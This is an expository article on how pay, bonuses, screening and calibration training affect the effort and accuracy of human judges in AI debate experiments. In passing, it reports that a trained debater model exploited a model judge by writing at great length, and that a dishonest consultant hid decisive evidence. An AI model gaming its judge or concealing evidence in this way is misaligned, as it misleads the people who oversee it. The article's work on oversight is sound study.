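# Payment schemes and effort incentives for human judges of AI debates

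## What debate judges do and what pay can change

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not settle the question alone reads the arguments and decides which answer is correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a training method in which two copies of a model argue, the judge picks the winner, and over many games the model learns to argue in whatever way wins. The method relies on the paper's claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, so honesty is the better strategy.

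"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but the first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stops reading at the passport objection misses this reply and picks Alaska instead of Bali. The judge doesn't need expertise but does need to read the whole debate.

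Researchers test debate on questions whose answers they already know. They hire the judges, many of them through online labour platforms such as Prolific. The debaters may be AI systems or people. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* proposed all-human experiments, arguing that lessons about human debaters would carry over to machines.

### One judgment from start to finish

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran debates among 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, and published several transcripts in full. One concerns "The Cool War", a science-fiction story about a Russian spy named Pashkov. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Both debaters have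 read the story, but the judge has not and starts at 50% for each answer.

The debaters write their openings without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 may be quoted from the story. The software highlights these quotes so that the judge knows they are genuine, but anything else could be invented. Debater A quotes a report that two Cuban agents, arrested with a cache of arms, say a Russian framed them. Debater B quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moves to 70% for B, complaining that A's evidence never mentions arms.

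It does mention them. Debater A protests, and on the next turn the judge admits the mistake, asks both sides for more, and moves to 60% for A. Debater A then points out that B's conversation happens earlier in the story than the arrests, and quotes a passage where Pashkov, who had stolen an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. Debater B quotes more of the arms sale but doesn't answer the point about timing. The judge ends the debate at 99% for A, whose answer is correct.

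The experimenter gets a verdict and a stated confidence from the judge, and can score either. Other studies use different procedures. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and fixed the length at three rounds. In one version, the judge read a finished transcript and could not ask questions. Judges stated a confidence between 5% and 95%.

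### Consultancy, the answer key and QuALITY

Experimenters compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the second debater adds anything. In consultancy, the judge talks to a single adviser, who tries to convince the judge of an answer the experimenter has assigned. That answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce whatever they rate highly.

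Michael and colleagues also ran the "Cool War" question as a consultancy, with a consultant assigned the wrong answer, B. The judge heard eleven speeches, demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story, and asked what a dishonest debater would cite in favour of A. The consultant mentioned the arrests but presented them as Pashkov learning that his partners had been caught. The invoice in the stolen car never came up. The judge finished at 60% for B, remarking that evidence might be hidden. The pair of transcripts was chosen to show the contrast, so it illustrates the paper's result but cannot establish it. Still, this judge got the question wrong after far more rounds than the debate judge who got it right.

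Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that consultancy is an artificially weak baseline for debate when the consultant has to defend an answer it would never have given. In their version, the consultant defends its own answer.

In all of these designs, accuracy means agreement with an answer key. The questions and key usually come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Debate researchers mostly use its hard subset, where a majority of annotators who had 45 seconds with the text chose wrongly and those with unlimited time chose correctly. They keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The stories are old science fiction, about 28,000 characters long on average in the set that Michael and colleagues used. General knowledge helps little because the plots are invented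 and the judge never sees the text. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's initial confidence was between 45% and 55%.

Hiding the text from judges makes debate's advantage harder to interpret. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from debaters fetching evidence and not from better checking of claims. They used programming and logic problems that the judge can inspect. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories with a known culprit.

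Answer keys also contain mistakes. One QUALITY question asks for the specialties of two doctors in the story "Rx". The keyed answer is "unknown", although a debater found the passage that names them as medicine and surgery. The judge gave "unknown" a 60% probability and was scored as correct. Debaters who had read the stories rated about 10% of the keyed answers as arguable and another 3% as wrong. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect reader would agree with the key about 92.5% of the time. They told judges to pick the answer the question writer had marked. An accuracy bonus on such questions therefore rewards judges for predicting the key, which is usually correct.

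### Model judges and human judges

Many recent studies use language models as judges because they cost less than people and don't require bonuses. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model through debate and had a weaker model judge every exchange eight separate times. Hiring people to judge on that scale would be too expensive for any research budget.

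Model judges are supposed to stand in for human judges. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too expensive for every debate, and suggested training a model to predict the human judge's decision. Such a model learns from careless verdicts as readily as from careful ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also includes human judges in its theory. The verifier's queries correspond to judgments by human raters, so the number of queries is the number of human judgments that training requires. A protocol that needs only a few depends more on each one.

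Models also respond to debate differently from people. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved the accuracy of human judges but had mixed effects on weaker models, and Khan and colleagues found people more accurate than models in every format they tried. Model judges also have weaknesses that training can exploit. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the debater attacking each answer learned to write at great length and won almost every time, until the researchers imposed a word limit. People have comparable weaknesses, and Liu and colleagues changed human verdicts by altering only the style of argument.

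### What the experimenter cannot see

An experimenter who hires a judge can see the verdict, the stated confidence and perhaps the time spent on the page, but not whether the judge compared the quotes or guessed after the opening lines. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this problem at the start of OpenAI's debate experiments in late 2019. The team had planned to collect large numbers of judgments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but moved away from the plan partly because workers there, even after screening, tried to finish as fast as possible.

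A wrong verdict can have more than one cause. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Better pay might reduce careless execution, but it cannot help when the decisive quotation is missing from the transcript. The experimenter cannot tell from the verdict alone which of these problems occurred.

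Pay can change four things about a judge's work:

- **Who takes part.** Base pay, the money a judge receives whatever the verdict, has to beat the other work on offer, and different offers attract different people. The mix matters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the benefits of debate were greatest for judges who already held mainstream views on COVID-19.
- **How hard they work.** An accuracy bonus, extra money for a correct verdict, gives the judge a reason to read the rebuttals.
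- **Whether they report what they believe.** A judge who is 70% sure, and whose bonus depends only on the chosen answer, loses nothing by claiming 99%. A proper scoring rule removes that freedom: it sets payment by stated probability so that the true belief earns most on average.
- **When they stop.** Where the judge decides how long the debate runs, a turn penalty, meaning a deduction for each extra round, makes the judge weigh another round against its price.

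A single payment often has several effects at once. For example, a large bonus may make judges read more closely and also attract people who overrate their own judgment.

### The effort condition

The link between a bonus and effort has a simple form. Let e be the effort a judge puts in, p(e) the probability of a correct verdict at that effort, and c(e) what the effort costs the judge in time and tedium, expressed in money. With base pay w and accuracy bonus b, a judge who cares only about money chooses e to make

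w + b·p(e) − c(e)

as large as possible. Accuracy rises with effort but by less and less, while each further minute costs at least as much as the one before. The judge therefore keeps working until

b·p′(e) = c′(e),

where the primes mark the change produced by a little more effort. In words, the judge stops when the bonus multiplied by the gain in accuracy from one more minute has fallen to the cost of that minute.

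Suppose ten minutes of reading raise a judge's accuracy from 50% to 70%, ten more raise it to 80%, and another ten to 85%, and the judge could earn $2 elsewhere in each ten minutes. The first ten minutes add 20 percentage points, which are worth 20% of the bonus for a correct verdict, so reading is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds $10. Below that, the judge guesses without reading. The second ten minutes are worthwhile only above $20 and the third only above $40, because each adds half as much accuracy as the ten minutes before.

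Base pay drops out of the condition. It determines whether the judge accepts the job, but once the money is certain, it gives the judge no reason to read further. The form of pay can still matter through c(e), because a judge on an hourly wage earns more by reading for another minute, whereas a crowd judge on a fixed fee loses a minute that could be spent on the next task.

The condition has no term for interest in the puzzle, pride in getting it right, reputation, or fear of rejection, and any of these can keep a judge reading after the money no longer justifies the effort. Michael and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of score and relied on a leaderboard to motivate judges. On Prolific, the buyer of a task can refuse poor work, which lowers the worker's approval rate. Carro and colleagues required a rate of 95%, and Liu and colleagues required 100%, so a crowd judge caught skimming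 may lose future jobs worth far more than one bonus. These motives probably account for much of judges' effort in practice. Liu and colleagues offered 50 cents for a correct verdict, a small fraction of what the invented judge above would demand. Even so, 369 of their 400 participants passed the checks on reading, though the software also made them wait before each new turn.

The condition also assumes that judges know their own p(e), but they often don't. A judge who feels certain after the openings sees no gain in reading on, whatever the bonus. Michael and colleagues blamed a quarter of the wrong verdicts in their human debates partly on judges who stopped after a single round, and suggested stronger rewards for correctness as one remedy. More money would help if a judge knew the risk of error but found another round too tedious, though it would help less if the judge saw no risk.

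The probability p(e) can also level off well short of certainty. When Barnes and colleagues replaced their hurried workers with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate, the debates still did not work reliably. They concluded that the debate format needed fixing.

### Lazy judges and keen ones

A judge who guesses is right half the time, no matter how good the debate is. Michael and colleagues report that, with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. If one judge in five had clicked at random instead, those figures would have fallen to about 77% and 69%, and debate's lead would have shrunk from ten points to eight.

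Half-hearted reading may harm debate more than random clicking, because the refutations come late. If the judge of "The Cool War" had stopped reading after the openings, they would have chosen B. Michael and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, compared with 20% of the consultancies they got wrong, though there were only about two dozen wrong verdicts in each format. An experimenter with lazy judges could conclude that debate fails even though the transcripts contained everything a careful reader needed.

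Unusually keen judges skew the result in the opposite direction. Six of the 19 participants at New York University belonged to the research team, and most of the rest were competitive debaters. They met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong and share tips. One tip was to ask an AI debater to summarize the whole story, since a model defending the wrong answer might reveal the right one. Such a trick raises accuracy by exploiting a habit of current models, so the result overstates how well debate would work with ordinary judges.

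However, a motivated judge also questions a consultant harder, so motivation does not necessarily widen debate's lead over consultancy. In some of the consultancies that Michael and colleagues describe, careful questioning drew out the right evidence.

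## Selecting judges and paying them a flat rate

Experimenters can try to find careful judges before the experiment begins. They test and train candidates, keep the better ones, and pay them a fixed wage for their time, with no bonus for correct verdicts. Careful reading then depends on the judges' conscientiousness or their wish to keep a well-paid job.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 workers through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning. They paid everyone a flat $35 an hour for training, testing and the experiments. Liu and colleagues paid their Prolific judges a base of $4.50 for about 15 minutes, or about $18 an hour.

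An hourly wage gives judges no reason to rush, but it also pays them more for working slowly. A high wage makes the job worth keeping. Khan and colleagues' judges worked more than a thousand hours and earned at least $35,000 in total, most of which went to the 21 people who passed the screening. A candidate who expects to earn well over $1,000 after passing has a reason to read carefully during the tests, even though no single answer earns a bonus.

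### Two weeks of training and screening

In the first week, each worker judged 24 questions, divided equally among four formats: debate and consultancy, each with and without questions from the judge. After every answer, the software showed the correct one. These were easy QuALITY questions about articles in the magazine *Slate*, while the main experiments used hard questions about science-fiction stories. Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether people who learn on easy problems with known answers can then judge hard problems without known answers, so they deliberately kept the two sets apart and never showed workers the answer to a hard question.

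In the second week, the workers got 24 hard questions with no answers shown. Khan and colleagues measured how often each worker's answers matched the group's consensus. They also read the written explanations that the software required with every judgment and rated the quality of each worker's explanations as high, medium or low. They had the answer key and could have ranked the workers by accuracy, but that would have broken their own rule about hard questions. They dropped everyone in the bottom quartile on agreement and everyone whose explanations were rated low, which left 21 workers.

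A quartile of 30 people is seven or eight, so only one or two of the nine workers who left can have been removed for their explanations alone. Khan and colleagues later checked the answer key and found that ranking the workers by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement.

### How much 24 questions can show

Suppose a judge would get 80% of such questions right in the long run. On a test of 24 questions, the standard error of the judge's score, which is the typical distance between the score and the true figure, is

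√(0.8 × 0.2 / 24) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 percentage points. A judge who deserves 80% will often score 71% or 88%. A weaker judge whose true accuracy is 70% will match or beat the 80% judge on about a quarter of such tests.

Noise on this scale can make useless screening look successful. If all 30 candidates have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, their scores will still differ by luck. The bottom quarter will average about 70% and the rest about 83%, so the experimenter will believe that the cut removed weak judges. In the next experiment, the remaining judges will average about 80%.

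If candidates differ in true accuracy, the cut helps modestly. If their true accuracies follow a bell curve around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, dropping the bottom quarter on a 24-question test raises the average true accuracy of those who remain by about 1 point. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the gain is about 3 points.

Halving the noise takes four times as many questions, or 96 per candidate. An experimenter could also reduce the noise by giving every candidate the same transcripts. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for each judge, even when two judges had the same question and format, and assigned each consultant's side at random. One candidate might therefore get mostly honest consultants and another mostly dishonest ones. The researchers did not give each judge an even split because a judge who had agreed with the first several consultants would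 then start to expect liars. Shared transcripts don't create this expectation as long as the sides in them are still random.

A better choice of questions might help too. Forecasting researchers face the same difficulty, since identifying a good forecaster takes months of predictions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper led by Mark Himmelstein, describes a one-hour test to do this. An early version of its abstract reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. A similar test for debate judges would need transcripts that careful readers judge correctly and careless readers misjudge.

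### Agreement as a substitute for the answer key

Screening by agreement works when the group is usually right. Suppose the consensus is correct on 90% of questions, and a judge with accuracy p makes mistakes independently of it. The judge then matches the consensus with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

A judge with 80% accuracy agrees with the consensus 74% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy agrees 66% of the time. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better judge still has the higher agreement rate. If the consensus were right only half the time, both judges would agree with it equally often, and the measure couldn't distinguish them. If it were usually wrong, the cut would remove the best judges first.

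Ranking workers by their agreement with the consensus suited Khan and colleagues' questions, because the consensus was a good guide to the correct answers. In their main trial, combining the stated confidences of up to six judges raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. However, the similarity between the rankings by agreement and by accuracy is weaker evidence if both came from the same 24 answers, since a worker who misread three transcripts by bad luck would drop in both. The match supports using agreement when there is no answer key, but it doesn't show whether the top workers would stay at the top.

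*Needle in a Haystack* (2022) also tested screening, using Mechanical Turk workers who rated summaries of texts. It compared 12 workers who had passed a qualification task and an endurance task with 276 who had done neither. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the unscreened workers scored about 0.08, while pairs of screened workers scored between 0.15 and 0.71. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different statistics. Screening did find more consistent workers, though some of the screened pairs still barely agreed.

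Agreement between judges is least reliable when a persuasive false argument fools most of them, which is the situation that worries debate researchers most. The one judge who saw through the argument then looks like the worst in the group. Paying judges for agreement has the same flaw. Reading judges' explanations partly fixes this, because a lone dissenter can point to the quotation that everyone else missed. Khan and colleagues rated the quality of the writing in these explanations, which also favours fluent writers. Rating the reasoning would work better.

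### A practice score that misled judges

Khan and colleagues also wanted judges to report their confidence honestly. During training, each worker saw an overall score calculated with a quadratic rule, which is a proper scoring rule, but no money depended on the score. The judges found it confusing, and many wrongly concluded that they could maximise it by giving the highest possible confidence on every question.

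The easy training questions may have encouraged this mistake. A judge who gets nearly all of them right is repeatedly rewarded for higher confidence and rarely incurs the heavy penalty for a confident error. The same habit would incur that penalty more often on the hard questions.

After the screening week, the researchers removed the score from the interface and explicitly told judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence, so that answers given with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time. They also had every judge complete a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. The game took one or two hours at the usual wage, so it cost $35 to $70 per judge.

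In Khan and colleagues' main trial, the judges of debates were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidences implied. The game may have contributed. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. On questions that asked for a numerical range, the analysts began overconfident and improved. On true-or-false questions, which are closer to a debate judge's choice between two answers, they began underconfident and became more so. Their accuracy on those questions fell from 80% to 76%, which could be due to chance. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made the analysts generally less confident without teaching them to tell when they were likely to be right. Neither study had an untrained comparison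 group, so the cause of the debate judges' underconfidence is uncertain.

### Training in place of a bonus

Randomised experiments on training come from forecasting, where people estimate the probability of political and economic events. In four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016, *Developing expert political judgment*) randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the control group's. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better.

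The forecasters' pay resembled a flat rate. They received gift certificates worth up to $250 for forecasting on enough questions, regardless of accuracy, although they could see how they ranked against others in their group. In the fourth year, trained forecasters spent 3.7 hours a week forecasting and untrained ones spent 4.1, a difference that was not significant. Training therefore seems to have helped people achieve more per hour. An accuracy bonus, by contrast, increases a judge's effort without changing their skill.

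Chang and colleagues' results also bear on whom to hire. Scores on tests of cognitive ability predicted accuracy in all four years, but measures of motivation, such as grit, did not. However, the analysis covers only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. These people were unusually persistent, so grit might matter more in a group that included people who quit.

Some of this training would be of little use to a debate judge. The principle most closely linked to accuracy was to compare an event with similar past events and ask how often they happened. That helps predict whether a ceasefire will hold, but it is hard to apply to a question about why a fictional spy sold arms to the Cubans. A debate judge needs to check whether a quotation supports the claim attached to it, and the forecasting courses did not teach that.

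Even very short training can change stated probabilities. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed nearly 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. A random subset first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been badly overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. Both groups still did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

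Caution of this kind improves a judge's probabilities without changing many verdicts. A judge who lowers their confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 70% gets a better score but is still wrong. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how the experimenter uses the confidences. If they are trustworthy, they let the experimenter discard doubtful judgments. When Khan and colleagues discarded judgments below 75% confidence in debates with finished transcripts, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%.

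### The main trial and the share of errors due to inattention

After five weeks of smaller experiments, the 21 judges each received 47 new questions to complete over four weeks. They returned 953 judgments. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model. They wrote sixteen versions of each argument and submitted the one that a model judge rated most persuasive. The human judges chose the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Current models are far stronger, so these accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest.

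The same people judged both formats, so selection cannot explain the gap between them. The comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is harder to interpret. Its 51 debate judges had already judged consultancies, and the researchers picked them from that pool for thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning. Any advantage for debate could therefore partly reflect better and more practised judges.

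To find out why judges erred, Khan and colleagues read the transcript and the judge's explanation for all 161 wrong answers. They could assign more than one cause to each error. Inattention, meaning that the judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence, contributed to 25% of the errors in debates and 11% of those in consultancies.

Careless mistakes spoiled 3% of judgments in debates (a quarter of the 12% that were wrong) and about 2.4% in the other format (11% of 22%). These proportions are roughly the same, so the percentages don't show that judges paid less attention in debates. Careless mistakes make up a larger share of the errors in debates because debates produced fewer errors of other kinds.

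By the same calculation, an accuracy bonus that eliminated every lapse of attention would have raised accuracy in debates by at most about 3 points. The most common problem, present in 67% of the debates judged wrongly, was that the honest debater chose poor quotations, which a judge reading a finished transcript cannot correct. In 74% of the consultancies judged wrongly, the judge failed to draw out key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Harder questioning might have prevented some of these errors, so the most that extra effort could have gained in consultancies is less clear.

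The low rate of lapses comes from vetted judges who earned $35 an hour and had to explain every verdict. The transcripts in the main trial were also short, at most 900 words. In a survey during the earlier experiments, none of the 16 judges who replied, out of 21, said they usually decided after the first round. Unscreened crowd judges with longer transcripts and no explanations to write could be much less attentive. Khan and colleagues did not run the trial with such judges, or with a bonus, so their results cannot separate the effects of selection, the wage and compulsory explanations on how carefully people judged.

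### What a screened group represents

Training and screening took 48 judgments from each of 30 workers, or 1,440 in total, which is 50% more than the main trial. This was worthwhile because the workers who passed stayed for months. Two weeks of tests would be excessive for a study like Liu and colleagues', where each participant judges one debate in about 15 minutes. That study used only a comprehension check on the instructions and a practice round with immediate feedback.

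A less visible drawback of selection is that the remaining judges no longer resemble the people who applied. Pareto's judges had passed the platform's vetting before Khan and colleagues removed those who disagreed with the group or wrote poorly. The 953 judgments came from only 21 people, so they show fairly precisely how those people judge but provide much less information about people in general.

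Whether this matters depends on whom the judges are meant to represent. Results from vetted judges are useful to a company that plans to vet its overseers in the same way, but an accuracy of 88% is probably too optimistic an estimate for ordinary crowd workers.

Screening's effect on debate's lead over consultancy is less clear. When Khan and colleagues used language models as judges, the lead grew as the judge became more capable, which suggests that selecting strong judges would exaggerate it. Their human results hint at the opposite, because judges differed from one another more in consultancy than in debate, mainly when the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer. If the weaker judges were the ones being fooled, removing them would help consultancy more than debate and narrow the gap. But each judge met only about eleven dishonest consultants. For a judge who resists 65% of them,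 the standard error is 14 percentage points, so much of that variation could be chance.

An experimenter can also give better judges more weight without dismissing the others. The Good Judgment Project, the team behind the forecasting training, identified its most skilled forecasters and gave their predictions more weight when it combined everyone's, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes. A debate experiment could do the same and report the results with and without the weights. It could also let a random few of the workers who fail the screening judge the main trial, then compare their accuracy with that of the workers who passed to see how much the screening helped.

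## Setting the size of an accuracy bonus

Screening can find careful judges, but a flat wage doesn't pay them more for taking care over a particular debate. An accuracy bonus does, and how much care they take depends on its size. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes and added 50 cents for a correct verdict. The base pay works out to $18 an hour, or 30 cents for each minute of a judge's time.

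Suppose careful reading raises a judge's accuracy from 70% to 80%. The judge then earns an extra 10% of the 50-cent bonus on average, or 5 cents, which pays for ten seconds of their time.

Careful reading takes longer than that. If it takes t extra minutes, each worth v, and raises accuracy by g, the effort condition gives a smallest sufficient bonus of

b = v·t / g.

For five extra minutes, this comes to $0.30 × 5 / 0.10 = $15, which is thirty times what Liu and colleagues offered and more than three times their base pay. The result depends heavily on the gain in accuracy:

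| Gain from five more minutes of reading | Bonus that repays the five minutes | Reading time that 50 cents repays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | $50 | 3 seconds |
| 5 points | $30 | 5 seconds |
| 10 points | $15 | 10 seconds |
| 20 points | $7.50 | 20 seconds |

These figures assume that the judge knows the gain, cares only about money, doesn't mind risk and values time at $18 an hour. Someone whose next-best task pays $9 an hour would need only half the bonus, and someone who enjoys detective stories might need none. The calculation also assumes that every minute of reading is taken from other paid work. Liu and colleagues' software made judges wait on each turn, so skimming didn't let them leave much sooner. A judge who has to wait anyway gives up little by reading, so even 50 cents could get them to read more carefully.

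### What else the money could buy

The experimenter pays the bonus for every correct verdict, including the many that a careless judge would also have reached. With a $15 bonus, a careful judge who is right 80% of the time earns an average bonus of $12, while a judge who skims and is right 70% of the time earns $10.50 on average. With base pay, each careful judge's verdict costs an average of $16.50.

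For $13.50, the experimenter could hire three judges without a bonus and take the majority verdict. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, which is nearly the same accuracy for less money. In practice, judges who read the same misleading transcript tend to make the same mistake, so the majority would be right somewhat less often. A majority verdict also doesn't measure how well one attentive person judges debates.

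Paying judges directly for the five minutes would cost only $1.50 each, but they can take the money and still skim. Combining this payment with a modest bonus may work better than either alone, because the payment covers their time and the bonus gives them a reason to spend it reading.

### Bonuses too small to matter

The best evidence on bonus size comes from crowd work. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. Everyone earned 50 cents. The researchers randomly offered 451 workers either no bonus or a bonus of 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. The 5-cent bonus did not improve the work, but larger bonuses did, with diminishing returns. On average, an extra dollar led workers to find 1.4 more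 mistakes.

Five cents was 10% of base pay, and Liu and colleagues' bonus was 11%. Ho and colleagues point to another study with a bonus of about this proportion, 3 cents on top of 30. That study, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011), compared fourteen schemes, including rewards for accuracy, competition for status and appeals to do the right thing. The team named two clear winners in a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One of them penalised workers for disagreeing with others. Each of the two added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. The rule attached to a small payment may therefore matter as well as its size, although luck will always be part of the reason two schemes out of fourteen did best.

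Very large bonuses can also look ineffective. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for spotting all five differences between two pictures, or for clicking a button more than 400 times in three minutes. The quality of the work and the time spent on the pictures did not vary with the size of the bonus. But base pay was one cent per task, so even the smallest bonus was four times the base. Ho and colleagues suggest that 4 cents may already have been enough to get workers' full effort. Yin and colleagues could not test this because they had no group without a bonus.

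It isn't obvious how to translate the proofreading result into a bonus for debate judges. Scaling by base pay gives $9 for Liu and colleagues' judges, because the $1 bonus was twice the base pay. Scaling by time gives $3, because $1 was ten minutes' earnings at the $6 an hour that Ho and colleagues aimed to pay. Both are well above 50 cents and well below $15. A smaller bonus could work in proofreading because workers can see that each mistake they find brings them closer to the target, whereas a debate judge can read for five more minutes and still choose the same answer.

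A higher fee per debate would be a poor substitute for a bonus. Yin and colleagues describe two experiments in which Mason and Watts (2009) paid Mechanical Turk workers a fixed amount per task and let them choose how many to do. Workers on higher pay completed more tasks but did not do them better. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* contrasts this result with several studies in which pay did improve the work, all using tasks that researchers could check for correctness. Researchers can also check judges' decisions in debate experiments that have an answer key.

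### Base pay as a hidden bonus

Base pay drops out of the effort condition only if judges are certain to receive it, and crowd workers have to worry about rejection. Ho and colleagues add this fear to the model. A worker who produces work of quality q expects a benefit of

p·Pr(base | q) + b·Pr(bonus | q) − c(q),

where p is base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of producing that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses about what the buyer will accept. If better work makes rejection seem less likely, a higher base payment is also a reason to work harder.

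Ho and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 proofreaders. Workers who were promised the base payment for finding a single mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without the promise. Among workers without it, an unconditional extra dollar raised the number of mistakes found by 1.3, as much as a dollar that depended on reaching the 75% target. Total pay averaged 97 cents per worker with the conditional dollar and $1.50 with the unconditional one.

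The reported differences imply that the unconditional dollar also helped workers who had the promise, by about 1.5 mistakes. These workers had almost no reason to fear rejection, so that fear doesn't explain the whole effect. Perhaps they doubted the promise, or felt that good pay deserved good work. In a later experiment, a surprise dollar improved work no more than the same money announced in advance. This suggests that delight at an unexpected gift wasn't the reason, but workers could still have been repaying generous terms.

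The risk of losing pay through rejection may have given Liu and colleagues' judges a stronger incentive to read carefully than the accuracy bonus did. If careful reading lowered a judge's perceived chance of rejection by 2 percentage points, it protected 9 cents of the $4.50 on average, compared with the 5 cents it earned through the bonus.

### When more effort doesn't help

An accuracy bonus works only if the money produces more effort and the effort produces better answers. *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013) uses this distinction in a model of how people behave during IQ tests, separating how much time people choose to spend from how that time improves their scores. Even when a bonus increases effort, the extra effort often doesn't improve the answers.

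Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested very high stakes on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions of one kind without a bonus, then two of another kind for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger sum was more than these students' typical monthly income. The questions were standard tests of faulty reasoning. One asked for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer 10, but the correct answer is 5. Other questions tested for anchoring, an error in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it.

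Students took about 40% longer with $130 at stake than with $1.30, but their error rate did not change detectably in five of the six tasks. They improved only on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even at the highest stakes, they got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students of economics to predict the results. These forecasters expected the larger bonus to improve performance by an average of 25%.

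The experiment could rule out improvements above 3 percentage points on some tasks, but only those above 18 points on others. The less precise results therefore leave room for a gain of 10 points, which would be valuable in a debate experiment. The result for response times is a clearer warning, because an experimenter who introduced a bonus and saw judges reading for 40% longer could easily conclude that the bonus had worked, even if their accuracy had not improved.

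The older evidence is similarly mixed. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants earned for good performance. Most often, the money made no difference to average performance. When it did, the change usually came from adding a modest incentive where there had been none, and seldom from raising an existing one. Camerer and Hogarth collected the studies informally, so their counts are only a rough guide, but individual studies help show where money improves performance.

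In one study, participants learned a list of 28 procedures that auditors look for in a company. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct item, with prizes for the top scorers, worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee. The extra effort helped a lot with recall but hardly at all with recognition. The bonus group recalled 12.0 items from memory, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group, and scored 16.3 against 15.8 when they only had to recognise the items on a new list.

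In another study, extra effort seems to have lowered accuracy. Participants predicted which students had won honours, and could use a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents per prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63% right.

Ho and colleagues also found that the effect of a bonus on crowd workers depended on the task. A $1 bonus improved both proofreading and judgments of whether two images were identical. It did not significantly improve the transcription of handwriting, where workers without a bonus already got 95% of words right. Nor did it help with transcribing heavily accented speech, although workers got only 75% of those words right. They probably could not make out the rest however often they listened.

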